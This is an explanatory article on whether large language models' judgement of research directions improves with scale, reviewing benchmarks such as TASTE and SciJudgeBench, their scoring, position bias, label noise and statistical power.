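# Whether AI Judgement About Research Directions Improves With Scale, and How It Is Measured

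## Research judgement, and what it means for it to improve with scale

Research judgement is the ability to tell which research problems, ideas, proposals or next steps are better before anyone knows the results. Many researchers call it research taste. Supervisors and grant panels use it when they cannot fund every idea, and several groups now try to measure it in large language models. These are the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, and they learn from very large amounts of text to produce written replies.

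Suppose a team has trained a language model to search biomedical papers and answer scientific questions from them. The system does better than systems without that training, but its score falls from 57% on questions that keep the source paper's wording to 45% on questions that avoid it. The team can pay for one more project and has two proposals. The first would give the system tools that scientists use, such as those for following citations from paper to paper and checking how reliable a source is. The second would have human specialists approve, revise or redirect the system's decisions as it works. Both are reasonable, and nobody can find out which is better without doing the work. The budget limit is invented, but the rest of the case is real. Trehan and Chopra (2026) put this choice and 79 others to language models in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction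 Choice*. The team's own paper had recommended the first proposal, and the second came from a similar paper.

Forecasters care about this ability because it may limit how far AI can automate AI research. AI agents (language models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a code editor) already write and run experiments quickly, and Benjamin Jones of Northwestern University considers the strength of the remaining bottlenecks one of the main factors in how much AI speeds up a field. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, describes two opposing expectations: that models will acquire taste, as they have acquired other abilities they once lacked, or that taste cannot come from scaling up data and computation at all.

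### Judging and proposing, problems and steps

Many writers count coming up with research proposals, as well as choosing between them, as taste. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines the two abilities separately. It defines the impact of a paper $p$ as the sum of its expected citations in each year after publication, $I(p) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}[c_t(p)]$. A model's judging ability is the probability that it picks the paper with the larger $I$ from two papers of the same field and period. Its proposing ability is the average $I$ of the ideas it writes when given a paper to start from.

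These definitions don't require proposing and judging to improve together, and there is some evidence that an AI can be good at one without being good at the other. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had AI agents propose 415 small experiments and rank them before anyone ran them. Language models acting as judges and auditors found 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new, but Kanke could not show that an agent's top-ranked experiment was better than the one it wrote down first. Most tests measure only judging, which is much easier to score.

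Choices also differ in scope. Anthropic says that among its own staff, a new employee fixes an export button, a more experienced one gets a goal and designs the approach, and the most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. It says its models still fall well short of people at choosing goals. Kanke cites a 2026 risk assessment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which found no evidence that any of four leading AI companies relied on agents to set research agendas.

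The published tests measure judgement at different levels. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) divides taste into picking problems, designing experiments and interpreting results, but it doesn't test the first, because every model and human expert works on a problem that Jaffe and Sherburn set in advance. *The Tasteful Agent* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests even smaller choices. It cuts off the record of an agent's work at a "decision fork", where two directions were open, and asks a model to choose between them. A model could do very well at these forks and still be unable to judge whether the task was worth starting.

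### Four senses of scale

"Scale" can mean the number of parameters, the amount of training, test-time compute or model generation in the claim that research judgement improves with scale. These often rise together, but a researcher can vary some of them separately.

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. The cleanest way to study the effect of having more of them is to compare models of several sizes from one family, all built by the same method. Tong and colleagues did this with five models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, ranging from 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters.

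The amount of computation used to train a model is usually called compute. A common estimate of it is $6ND$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. Bigger models therefore tend to use more compute, although training a small model for longer also uses more. Tong and colleagues further trained each of their Qwen models on pairs of papers with known citation counts and tested it before and after, which shows the effect of that training at a fixed model size.

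Test-time compute is the computation a model spends on reasoning before it answers. Users can often adjust it with a single setting, without changing the model. Pan and colleagues, for instance, ran the same questions through two OpenAI models at three levels of reasoning effort.

Comparing model generations means comparing newer models with older ones. Developers of the leading systems seldom publish parameter counts, so most trend lines for research judgement use release dates. Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026 and measured how much computing time each model's experiments needed to match a human expert's result. By that measure, the best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

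A line like that does not isolate the effect of size. OpenAI's GPT-5 is the standard counterexample. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than its predecessor but did better on many tasks, because OpenAI had focused on the later stage of training that teaches a model to reason. Test conditions also change along the line. Jaffe and Sherburn ran almost every reasoning model at its highest available setting, and they gave GPT-4 and GPT-4o a simpler set of actions than the newer models had. They did use the same coding agent to carry out all the experiments, which held one important condition constant.

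Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the causes statistically by relating 809 models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, to their training compute, release period and developer. The models were released between October 2022 and March 2025. Across all models, compute accounted for 32% of the variation in scores. Even models from the same company could differ more than fortyfold in how efficiently they turned compute into performance.

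At the frontier, by contrast, compute explained 80% to 90% of performance, so it would be wrong to treat a trend among the best models as unrelated to scale. But compute has grown as methods have improved, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) identifies this correlation as a common obstacle to separating their effects. MMLU-Pro is also an exam with known answers, and the data from Mertens and colleagues stop before GPT-5, so it is unknown how far their frontier figure applies to research judgement.

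### How a comparison test works

In the usual test, a model picks one of two options, and the tester checks the pick against a reference, the answer the test counts as correct. The share of correct picks is the pairwise accuracy, and guessing gives 50% on average. In small tests, luck can change the accuracy a lot. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) uses 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and on 92 independent pairs, the accuracy of pure guessing has a standard deviation of about five percentage points.

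Language models also tend to favour an option because of its position in the prompt, and this position bias distorts scores that don't correct for it. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini mostly preferred whichever answer came first on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), the same model tended to favour the second option when comparing summaries of texts. In 273 of the 329 comparisons where its verdict depended on the order, it chose the second position in both orders. Because the direction of the bias can differ between tests, a tester cannot measure it once and subtract it.

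*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that position bias is worst when the options are close in quality. This is a problem for tests of research judgement, because their designers often want two plausible options. Recent models still have this bias. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals moved a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points.

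The remedy is to show every pair twice, once in each order. Testers then score the two answers in one of two ways. They can average over the orders, or they can use both-orders scoring, which counts a pair as right only if the model picks correctly both times. Take the biomedical team again, with the citation tools as the reference answer:

| Behaviour of the model | Citation tools listed as A | Citation tools listed as B | Average over orders | Both-orders score |
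|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "A" | right | wrong | 50% | 0% |
| Guesses afresh each time | right half the time | right half the time | 50% | 25% |
| Always prefers the citation tools | right | right | 100% | 100% |

A model that always answers "A" shows no judgement, yet it averages 50% across the two orders, the same as guessing. Its both-orders score is 0%. Each pair on which a model's choice changes with the order contributes one right answer and one wrong one, so the average equals the both-orders score plus half the share of such pairs. For example, a model that is right in both orders on 50% of pairs and changes its choice on another 20% averages 60%.

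Similar percentages from different papers can therefore mean very different things. The best model in *TASTE* scored 60%, where guessing gives 50%. The best model tested by Pan and colleagues scored 59.7% under both-orders scoring, where guessing gives 25%.

The choice of scoring can also change the apparent effect of size. Before any extra training, the smallest Qwen model of Tong and colleagues scored 5.3% on their main test, which required consistent answers under a swap, and the model with 7 billion parameters scored 50.2%. A result so far below 25% hardly means that the small model has a gift for picking the wrong paper. More likely it mostly stuck to one position, or gave answers that nobody could use. Part of the steep climb from 5.3% is then a gain in answering consistently, which a model needs before its judgement can show. (Whether such climbs are gradual or abrupt is the subject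 of a separate dispute about "emergent" abilities.)

When test answers are free text instead of a choice, the grader is often another language model, called an LLM judge. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues in which strong models agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time. LLM judges have known faults besides position bias. *DIAL* (2026) lists a bias related to answer length, and *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes research in which judges favoured their own text and text that resembled it.

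That last fault can distort trends across models. Anthropic asked several Claude models what to do next in a stalled piece of research, and a separate Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, compared their suggestions with the human's choice. Knowing the outcome helps the judge a good deal, but newer models could still score higher partly because they write more like the judge.

Contamination is the presence of test answers, or of later facts that reveal them, in a model's training data. A model trained on hundreds of papers citing a result can identify that result as influential without using judgement. Newer models are usually trained on more recent text, so an old test can get easier with each generation even if the models' judgement does not improve. Trehan and Chopra used papers from December 2025 to February 2026, after the stated training cutoffs of the models they tested.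 Jaffe and Sherburn wrote their tasks from scratch and keep them secret, which protects the test for longer but stops outsiders from inspecting the tasks.

### What counts as the right answer

Testers can't measure the quality of a research idea directly, so they use proxies they can record. Baig and colleagues use the preferences of experienced researchers, and Tong and colleagues use citations. Pan and colleagues treat the direction that led to the better outcome as the right choice at a fork, while Jaffe and Sherburn score the results of the experiments a model chose to run. Trehan and Chopra use the directions that authors recommended for their own projects, but don't treat them as objectively correct. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) use peer reviewers' soundness scores on 1,099 proposals reconstructed from conference submissions.

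Each of these also reflects something other than quality. The researchers whom Baig and colleagues recruited at first agreed with one another only 53% of the time, about as often as they would by chance. Trehan and Chopra, drawing on earlier research on science, point out that citations depend heavily on the authors' visibility and the venue's prestige. Authors may recommend the next step that suits their own skills and equipment. An experimental result is the strongest evidence of these, but it shows that an approach worked on a given problem, which may not have been worth solving. In *Measuring what matters*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 AI benchmarks for this kind of gap between what a test scores and what it claims to measure, and concluded that very few were rigorous.

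The references can also contradict each other. Kanke describes two linked studies by Si and colleagues. In the first, expert researchers rated a language model's ideas as more novel than people's, without knowing the source of each idea. In the second, other researchers carried out the ideas, and the advantage disappeared.

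## Tests against the preferences of experienced researchers

One way to test a model's research judgement is to check whether it prefers the same proposals as experienced researchers. But researchers often disagree with each other, and a model can hardly predict one expert's preference if other experts don't share it. Baig and colleagues built TASTE, a set of 92 comparisons, and most of their work went into finding pairs of proposals on which researchers' preferences were stable enough to use.

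### How TASTE works

A single model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, wrote all the proposals in TASTE. Baig and colleagues began with 93 proposals that researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research (an AI safety organisation) and the UK's AI Security Institute had written for a four-month research fellowship. They asked Opus 4.6 to work out what questions might have prompted these proposals. One of the resulting questions was what research would help when defences score well on benchmarks but fail against new attacks in real use.

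Baig and colleagues discarded weak questions and added some of their own, ending up with 45 questions. Opus 4.6 wrote 80 proposals for each question, then graded them and kept 20. With some human guidance, an AI agent chose three of the 20 for variety and resemblance to the human-written proposals. After a final round of polishing, there were 135 proposals of roughly 250 words each.

Ten AI safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, judged the proposals. Four researchers worked on each question. Each researcher first read the three proposals alone and gave each an overall score from 1 (a typical LLM idea) to 5 (the idea of an experienced full-time researcher), with a confidence level of weak, medium or strong. The four then split into two pairs to discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. Neither pair heard the other's discussion, so the two sets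 of revised scores could be checked against each other.

Scores also allow comparisons between proposals written for different questions. If a researcher gave one proposal a 4 and another a 2, Baig and colleagues assumed she preferred the first. They kept a pair only if the researcher was strongly confident in both scores after the discussion and the scores differed by at least two points. This produced 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so they limited each proposal to ten appearances. That left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

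To estimate how well a human expert would do, they compared each label with the scores of researchers from the other discussion pair. Often no researcher in that pair had scored both proposals, so they drew a score for each proposal separately and compared the two. On the 85 proposal pairs where the scores didn't tie, the other researchers agreed with the label 77% of the time.

### Why the researchers disagreed

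Agreement between the two pairs of researchers was initially 53% and rose to 68% for judgements that a researcher held with strong confidence after a discussion.

Across all confidence levels, agreement was 49% after the discussions, slightly lower than before. It rose only among strong-confidence judgements, from 59% on 70 comparisons to 68% on 58. A nine-point difference between samples of that size is only about one standard error, so the evidence that discussion helps is weak. Baig and colleagues also averaged each confident researcher's first score with their partner's, which gave 57% agreement, so if discussion helps, it does more than average two people's scores.

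Requiring a gap of two points had a larger effect. It raised agreement from 68% to 83% for proposals that answered the same question, although only 18 comparisons remained, and from 64% to 79% for proposals that answered different questions.

Baig and colleagues also recorded the discussions and had another Anthropic model, Fable 5, sort 129 disagreements by main cause. In 23% of cases the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. In 21% they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. In 17% one researcher had misread the proposal, in 9% one did not know of relevant earlier work, and in 6% both found the text confusing.

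Conversation can clear up a misreading or fill a gap in someone's knowledge, but those problems account for only about a third of disagreements. In one discussion, a researcher liked a plan to check whether jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) leave detectable traces, because it was a simple first step. Her partner thought it lacked novelty. They understood each other but still preferred different plans.

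### How the models did

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, each at the highest reasoning setting it completed. Every model judged each pair of proposals in both orders, with and without the original question, and each time gave a probability that one proposal had the higher score. The model's pick was the proposal favored by the average of these probabilities. Fable 5 did best with 60%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did worst with 41%.

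The scores show no clear rise with release date:

| Release period | Models | Lowest and highest score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 to April 2026 | 6 | 41% and 56% | 50% |
| May and June 2026 | 6 | 46% and 60% | 54% |
| July 2026 | 7 | 48% and 59% | 52% |

Anthropic's five Opus versions, from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5, scored 54%, 45%, 49%, 55% and 51%. Haiku 4.5, the oldest model in the test, scored 56%, higher than most of the newer models.

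Fable 5's score rose with more test-time compute, from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at maximum effort. Baig and colleagues then tried a harder format, in which the model sees and rates one proposal at a time, and the higher-rated proposal counts as its preference. Fable 5's score rose from 46% to 58% in this format. No other model improved in both formats.

I would not put much weight on a 12-point gain by a single model, because on 92 pairs that is a net change of about 11 pairs.

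The second format uses the same pairs as the first, so it does not independently confirm the result. The rise persists on the 52 pairs left after excluding the four most frequent proposals, but it is weaker when the model is prompted for its own opinion.

That change of prompt also affects the ranking. For the main results, Baig and colleagues asked each model to predict how a particular researcher had scored the proposals. When they asked for the model's own judgement instead, Fable 5 stayed at 60%. Opus 5, one of the newest models, rose from 51% to 62% and tied for first place with Haiku 4.5, the oldest, which rose from 56%.

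### Where the models went wrong

Models with more position bias, meaning that their probabilities shifted more when the two proposals swapped places, tended to score lower (correlation −0.46), even though the scoring averages over both orders. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max had the largest shift. Fable 5's probabilities shifted by only 4 points on average, no more than they varied when it saw the same order twice.

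The models also gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered its question. The instructions told both researchers and models to judge the ideas themselves, because all the proposals answered their questions well enough. Yet when two proposals shared a question, 42% of the models' written justifications relied mainly on how well each proposal answered it, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Fable 5 was right on 69% of pairs with different questions, but on only 31% of pairs with the same question. Hiding the question raised the average accuracy of five leading models on same-question pairs by 17 points. With only 18 such pairs, that is a gain of about three pairs per model, but the justifications also support the explanation that the models gave the question too much weight.

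A third problem is how the models weigh different qualities. Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, more feasible and more novel. The models' overall choices closely followed their ratings of importance, with correlations between 0.56 and 0.83, but those ratings had little relation to the researchers' choices (0.07 to 0.23). The models' ratings of novelty matched the researchers' choices better (0.36 to 0.51), but the models hardly used novelty when choosing.

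Adding examples of past scores and comments to the models' instructions did not reliably fix this. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, rose from 59% to 66%, but Opus 5 fell from 51% to 41%. The justifications suggest that the models were often learning the habits of individual researchers. In one, the model noted that a researcher rarely gave high scores and disliked projects built on synthetic data, and based its prediction on that. Learning these habits can raise a model's score on TASTE without making it any better at judging research.

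### What 92 pairs can show

A score from guessing on 92 independent pairs has a standard error of about five percentage points ($\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 92} \approx 0.052$), so about 95% of guessers would score between 40% and 60%. Baig and colleagues describe Fable 5 as narrowly above chance and the other 18 models as within the range of chance.

Testing many models makes even Fable 5's result less impressive. If 19 models guessed independently, the best of them would score about 60% on average. Their scores would have a standard deviation of 5.2 points, close to the actual 5.1. Real models don't guess independently, so this doesn't prove that they all lack judgement. But the main scores alone give little reason to think that one model is better than another.

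Telling good models apart would take a much larger test. Suppose that one model's true accuracy is 60% and another's is 55%, and that each answers its own separate set of $n$ pairs. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.60 \times 0.40 + 0.55 \times 0.45)}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}530$$

pairs per model. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Giving both models the same pairs is more efficient, because the pairs on which they are both right or both wrong drop out of the comparison. If the two models differed on a fifth of the pairs, around 630 would be enough. That is still almost seven times the size of TASTE, whose pairs are also not independent, since four proposals account for 40 of them.

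The lack of a trend is only weak evidence that judgement has stopped improving, because the models in the test came out over only nine months and a real gain of a few points in that time could easily have gone unnoticed.

Errors in the labels are a separate problem, and adding more pairs does not remove it. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that two equally good researchers each identify it with probability $p$, making their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

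$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.77,$$

which gives $p \approx 0.87$. Even a perfect judge would disagree with the label whenever the researcher behind it had made a mistake, and so would score about 87%. The 77% is what another researcher of the same ability would score, not the highest score possible.

The 87% depends on those assumptions. When Baig and colleagues removed the surplus pairs at random instead of by their fixed rule, human agreement ranged from 70% to 82%, which would put the ceiling anywhere from 82% to 90%. The researchers may also differ in accuracy, because the labels come from people who were confident, while the people checking them could have any level of confidence. If the labelers were right 95% of the time and the checkers 80%, they would also agree 77% of the time, but a perfect judge would score 95%. The ceiling could also be lower than 87%, because researchers from the same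 small field may agree on the same wrong belief, and their agreement then overstates how often they are right.

However, label errors can't explain most of the gap between models and people. On 63 of the pairs, most of the comparisons with the other researchers supported the label. Under the simple model above, a label that a second researcher supports is right about 98% of the time. On those 63 pairs, Fable 5 scored 64% and Kimi K3 scored 57%.

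### What the proposals, raters and filters leave out

TASTE covers a narrow range of research ideas because Opus 4.6 wrote and graded every proposal. Opus 4.6 had already discarded the proposals it rated lowest, so the remaining differences may be mostly ones it missed. This might partly explain why it scored only 45%, and models with similar training could be affected in the same way.

The final test also contained few strong proposals, as the researchers who provided the labels gave only eight of the 50 a score of 4 or 5. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), which compares proposals by AI agents with papers that researchers published in 2026, expert reviewers who didn't know the source rated the AI proposals lower, especially on expected success. A test that included good human proposals, as the studies by Si and colleagues did, might contain clearer differences in quality. Baig and colleagues tried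 one such comparison, without discussions or confidence ratings. The human and AI proposals each won about half the time, but the reviewers also agreed with each other only about half the time, so the result provides little evidence about the quality of either group.

Ten researchers took part, but only six supplied labels for the final 92 pairs, and two of those six labelled 65 of them. Other researchers checked these labels, but a model whose choices happened to match those two people's taste would do very well. Different researchers might have produced a different ranking of models.

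The filters make the labels more reliable by keeping only the cases that one researcher found clear. Many real decisions are between proposals that look about equally good, and TASTE contains none of these. The human score of 77% also applies only to the filtered pairs. Before filtering, experts agreed with a colleague 53% of the time. One proposal in a close pair might still be better than the other, but the researchers' preferences can't show which.

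A reader of Baig and colleagues' LessWrong post on TASTE also questioned whether anyone in the study had enough time to think. The reader estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion, while Fable 5 used very little reasoning and could not search the web. The objection is fair, because researchers who didn't know the earlier work caused 9% of the disagreements, and an hour of reading would probably have helped them. TASTE compares quick impressions, which might differ from the views either side would reach after careful study.

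A low score on TASTE does not imply that models are poor at every part of research. The newer Opus 5.5 did better than the human baseline on Jaffe and Sherburn's experimental tasks.

### Related tests with other references

Three related tests score models against different references, and scores rise across models on only two of them. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) uses ratings of arguments, mostly by one expert, and newer models generally match those ratings better. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines a larger version of that dataset with tests of logical consistency and decision theory, and the combined score has risen steadily since late 2024. *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses an index calculated from publication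 data instead of expert preferences, and its results show no clear trend.

The dataset of arguments covers subjects such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety, where nobody can look up the right answer. Cooper and colleagues reasoned that experts who disagree about a conclusion can still agree on whether an objection is good. They collected 951 objections to short texts and rated each for qualities such as correctness, clarity and overall strength. Emery Cooper rated 946 of them, and five other people each rated fewer.

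One of the texts contains an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, the second is that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and the conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One objection is that the first premise already contains an "ought". The experts gave this objection a score of almost zero, because the premise is only about what someone believes, but Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 out of 1. The experts gave nearly full marks to an objection to the second premise, because calling all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs true means endorsing her moral beliefs too.

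Cooper and colleagues score a model by comparing how it and the expert rank objections to the same text. Putting two objections in the wrong order adds more to the error when the expert saw a bigger difference between them. Random answers give an average error of 0.173. A version of GPT-4 from January 2024 had an error of 0.152, GPT-4.1 had 0.127 and GPT-5 had 0.080. More capable versions within a generation usually did better too. GPT-5 mini had an error of 0.103 and GPT-5 nano had 0.152. There were exceptions, and many neighbouring models had scores too close to tell apart, but the overall improvement is much larger than the uncertainty in any one score.

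Extra reasoning made little difference. Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of the same or closely related models, one with a "thinking" mode or reasoning training and one without. Reasoning reduced the error in six pairs, increased it in three and left it unchanged in one, and the differences were generally small. Cooper and colleagues suggest that developers train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and coding, and that it doesn't carry over well to philosophical arguments. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the result does not conflict with Fable 5's later gain.

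The experts' ratings were closer to each other than to the models' ratings. On 209 objections that Caspar Oesterheld and Cooper both rated, their ratings differed by 0.139 on a combined measure, while GPT-5's differed from Cooper's by 0.208. On a smaller set, four to six people discussed their ratings for seven or eight hours and settled all but three of their large disagreements. Arguments may be easier to agree on than research proposals because most of what a reader needs to judge an argument is on the page. The value of a proposal depends on how its experiments will turn out, and differing expectations about this were the most common cause of disagreement in TASTE.

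Two features of the dataset could inflate models' scores. The objections written by models are disproportionately weak, and the long ones written by researchers are almost always strong, so a model could gain points by recognising the style. Cooper also checked some of her ratings against those of the strongest models and could revise hers afterwards, which may have moved the reference ratings slightly towards those of the models. However, the group deliberately added objections on which the best models disagreed, which makes the test harder for those models.

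The Conceptual Reasoning Index gives 60% of its weight to the enlarged dataset of 1,461 arguments. Another 20% goes to 567 consistency checks. For example, a model should not give a higher probability to A and B together than to A alone. The final 20% goes to 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory. Random guessing would score 0 on the index, and the highest possible score is 100.

Like TASTE, the index has a ceiling below 100 because human ratings are noisy. Cooper and colleagues estimate that a perfect judge would score about 85 on the arguments and 100 on the other two parts, so the ceiling is $0.6 \times 85 + 0.2 \times 100 + 0.2 \times 100 = 91$. Opus 5 had the highest score in August 2026, at 73.6. The trend line follows each company's most capable model at the time of its release, so it compares model generations. Part of the rise comes from abilities other than judging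 quality. A model can be perfectly consistent and still wrong, and Fable 5 already answers 98% of the decision theory questions correctly.

Opus 5 leads on conceptual reasoning but scores about as well as random guessing in the main version of TASTE. Judging arguments and judging proposals may be different abilities, of which only the first has improved much. But the dataset of arguments is also better able to detect progress, because it has far more comparisons and covers a longer period, starting with much weaker models. TASTE might show a rise too if it included GPT-3.5 and a thousand more pairs.

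In SciTaste-Bench, models read the titles and abstracts of 300 published papers in six fields, from physics to finance, and estimate a score from 0 to 100 for each. The reference score is a weighted sum of seven measures. Citations count for 29.5% and journal prestige for 15.3%. The number of authors and countries on the team counts for 10.1%, which is odd for a measure of scientific taste. Gao and colleagues derived all the weights from 998 papers in quantum physics and applied them to every field.

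They tested ten models with no tools, with web search, with nine tools for looking up publication data, and with both. On their measure of relative error, converted to a scale where 100 is best, the models scored between 16 and 30 without tools. The look-up tools raised Qwen 3.8 Max's score from 28 to 52 and Fable 5's from 28 to 47, but lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's from 19 to 11. For several models, access to tools mattered more than the choice of model. All ten models are recent, so the test could not have shown much of a trend across generations.

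The gains from the tools are weak evidence of better judgement. One tool returns a paper's citation count, which is the largest component of the reference score, and another returns the name of its journal, so a model that uses them is partly looking up the answer. On the three measures closest to originality (novelty of content, new combinations of concepts, and how far a paper breaks with earlier work), the models' estimates were almost uncorrelated with the reference, with or without tools.

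## Tests against later citations

Ten researchers had to read, score and discuss proposals to produce the 92 comparisons in TASTE. Citation counts are public, so Tong and colleagues could build more than 700,000 comparisons without that effort. Their best model picks the more cited of two papers in 83% of test pairs, under a scoring rule where random guessing scores 25%. Leading models did poorly on a smaller test that also used citations. Most of the difference seems to come from what the models read and which papers they compare.

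### What citations measure

A citation usually means that another researcher found a paper worth mentioning. A citation count combines many people's decisions over several years, so it depends less on one person's taste than an expert's score does. Citation counts also correlate with other kinds of recognition. *SciImpact* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that papers mentioned in patents or the media are 5 to 18 times as likely as a random paper to become high-impact.

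Researchers were predicting citations long before large language models existed. According to *MIRAI* (2026), early systems relied on hand-picked features such as a paper's authors and venue, and later ones used numerical representations of its text. Some specialised systems now predict citations well. *LLM-Metrics* (Shen, Zhao and Zhu, 2026) mentions one whose predictions for biomedical papers had a correlation of 0.83 with the actual figures.

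But much of what makes citations predictable has little to do with quality. Shen and colleagues list three standard complaints about citation counts. A paper typically needs three to five years to collect enough citations for a meaningful assessment. Mathematics papers receive far fewer than biomedical papers. And well-known authors and institutions attract extra attention because of their reputation, which sociologists call the Matthew effect. Fashion also affects the counts, since a mediocre paper on a crowded topic has more potential readers than an excellent one on a quiet topic.

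The count also treats all citations as equal, though one may credit the method a whole project depends on and another may fill out a list of related work. In *Crystal*, Collison, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) try to recover this difference by having a language model rank all the works a paper cites by their impact on that paper.

Testers can control for age and field by comparing only papers of the same age and field, but the effects of fame and fashion on citation counts are harder to remove.

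### Training a model to predict citations

Tong and colleagues define judging ability as a model's expected accuracy at picking the paper with the larger expected impact from a pair matched by field and period. Impact is summed over all future years, so it could be infinite for both papers, but they can still be compared if the gap between their running totals approaches a fixed value or keeps growing in one direction. Nobody can observe expected citations, so the label instead records which paper had more actual citations on the day of the count.

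The data come from 2.1 million papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post their work, mostly in physics, mathematics and computer science. Tong and colleagues paired papers from the same subcategory and a similar date, and kept a pair if the citation counts differed by at least 8 and by at least 30% of the higher count. This gave 720,341 training pairs, 83% of them from physics. They call the whole dataset SciJudgeBench. Its main test has 1,000 pairs of papers that do not appear in the training data. In each pair, the more cited paper has at least 32 more citations than the other and at least twice as many.

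For each pair, the model reads the titles, abstracts and publication dates, reasons in writing, and answers which paper has the higher citation count. Tong and colleagues train it by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. The model answers each training pair eight times. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the training method compares each reward $r_i$ with the rest of its group:

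$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

If two of the eight answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right answers get about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6, so training shifts the model towards the reasoning that led to the right answers. A penalty keeps it from moving too far from the original model.

Tong and colleagues applied this to two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, and to the older Qwen2.5 models and a Llama model. The table gives both-orders scores for the two Qwen3 models before and after training.

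| Test | Pairs | 4B model | 30B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 1,000 | 58.1% → 77.3% | 69.7% → 82.7% |
| Main test, after training on computer science only | 1,000 | 58.1% → 68.9% | 69.7% → 76.4% |
| Papers from 2025 | 904 | 64.7% → 80.9% | 71.7% → 83.1% |
| Peer reviewers' scores | 611 | 65.3% → 79.4% | 76.8% → 88.5% |
| Online attention | 599 | 70.5% → 82.6% | 78.1% → 86.3% |
| Biology papers | 160 | 53.1% → 56.3% | 65.0% → 70.6% |

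OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the main test. The trained 30B model scored about 1.1 percentage points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.4 was ahead in computer science, by 87.5% to 83.5%, while the trained model was ahead in mathematics and in physics, the field that supplied most of its training pairs. The training seems to have brought a much smaller model up to a level that a leading general model had already reached without it.

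Some of the gain may also come from more consistent answers. The untrained 4B model failed 41.9% of the pairs under both-orders scoring. If all of those failures came from changing its answer with the order, its average over the two orders would have been 79%, slightly above the trained model's both-orders score. It is unlikely that all of them did, but the scores in the table can't separate better judgement from greater consistency.

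### How far the learned judgement transfers

The result on papers from 2025 is the best evidence that the training did more than help the models recall famous papers. Some of those papers came out before Alibaba released the Qwen3 models, so Tong and colleagues also looked separately at the 194 pairs from September to December, which the models could not have read because both had already been released. The 4B model rose from 68.6% to 80.4% on these pairs, and the 30B model from 69.6% to 81.4%. However, Tong and colleagues took the citation counts in July 2026, when the papers were seven to eleven months old. Counts that early mostly reflect how quickly a paper caught on, while the definition of judgement is about long-run citations.

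A model trained only on computer science also improved in every other field, by 3 to 10 percentage points. Tong and colleagues infer that different fields share some patterns of scientific value. But the fields may share other patterns too, such as broad claims in abstracts, and a model that had only learned to answer consistently would also improve in every field. On 160 pairs of biology papers from bioRxiv, which supplied none of the training data, the 4B model judged five more pairs correctly after the full training, and the 30B model nine more. These gains are weak evidence of transfer because the test had so few pairs.

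The other two rows use references that aren't based on citations. The peer reviewers' scores come from ICLR, a large machine learning conference, and the trained models predicted them well. But Tong and colleagues drew these pairs from the top and bottom tenth of each year's submissions, with a median gap of 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. Telling an outstanding submission from a very weak one is much easier than most decisions about what to work on.

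The gain on online attention scores is harder to interpret. The scores come from Altmetric, which tracks mentions in news, social media, policy documents and similar places. Tong and colleagues take the gain as a sign that the models' judgement generalises. It could be explained at least as well by the models having learned to recognise popular subjects, since papers on those subjects tend to get both citations and press.

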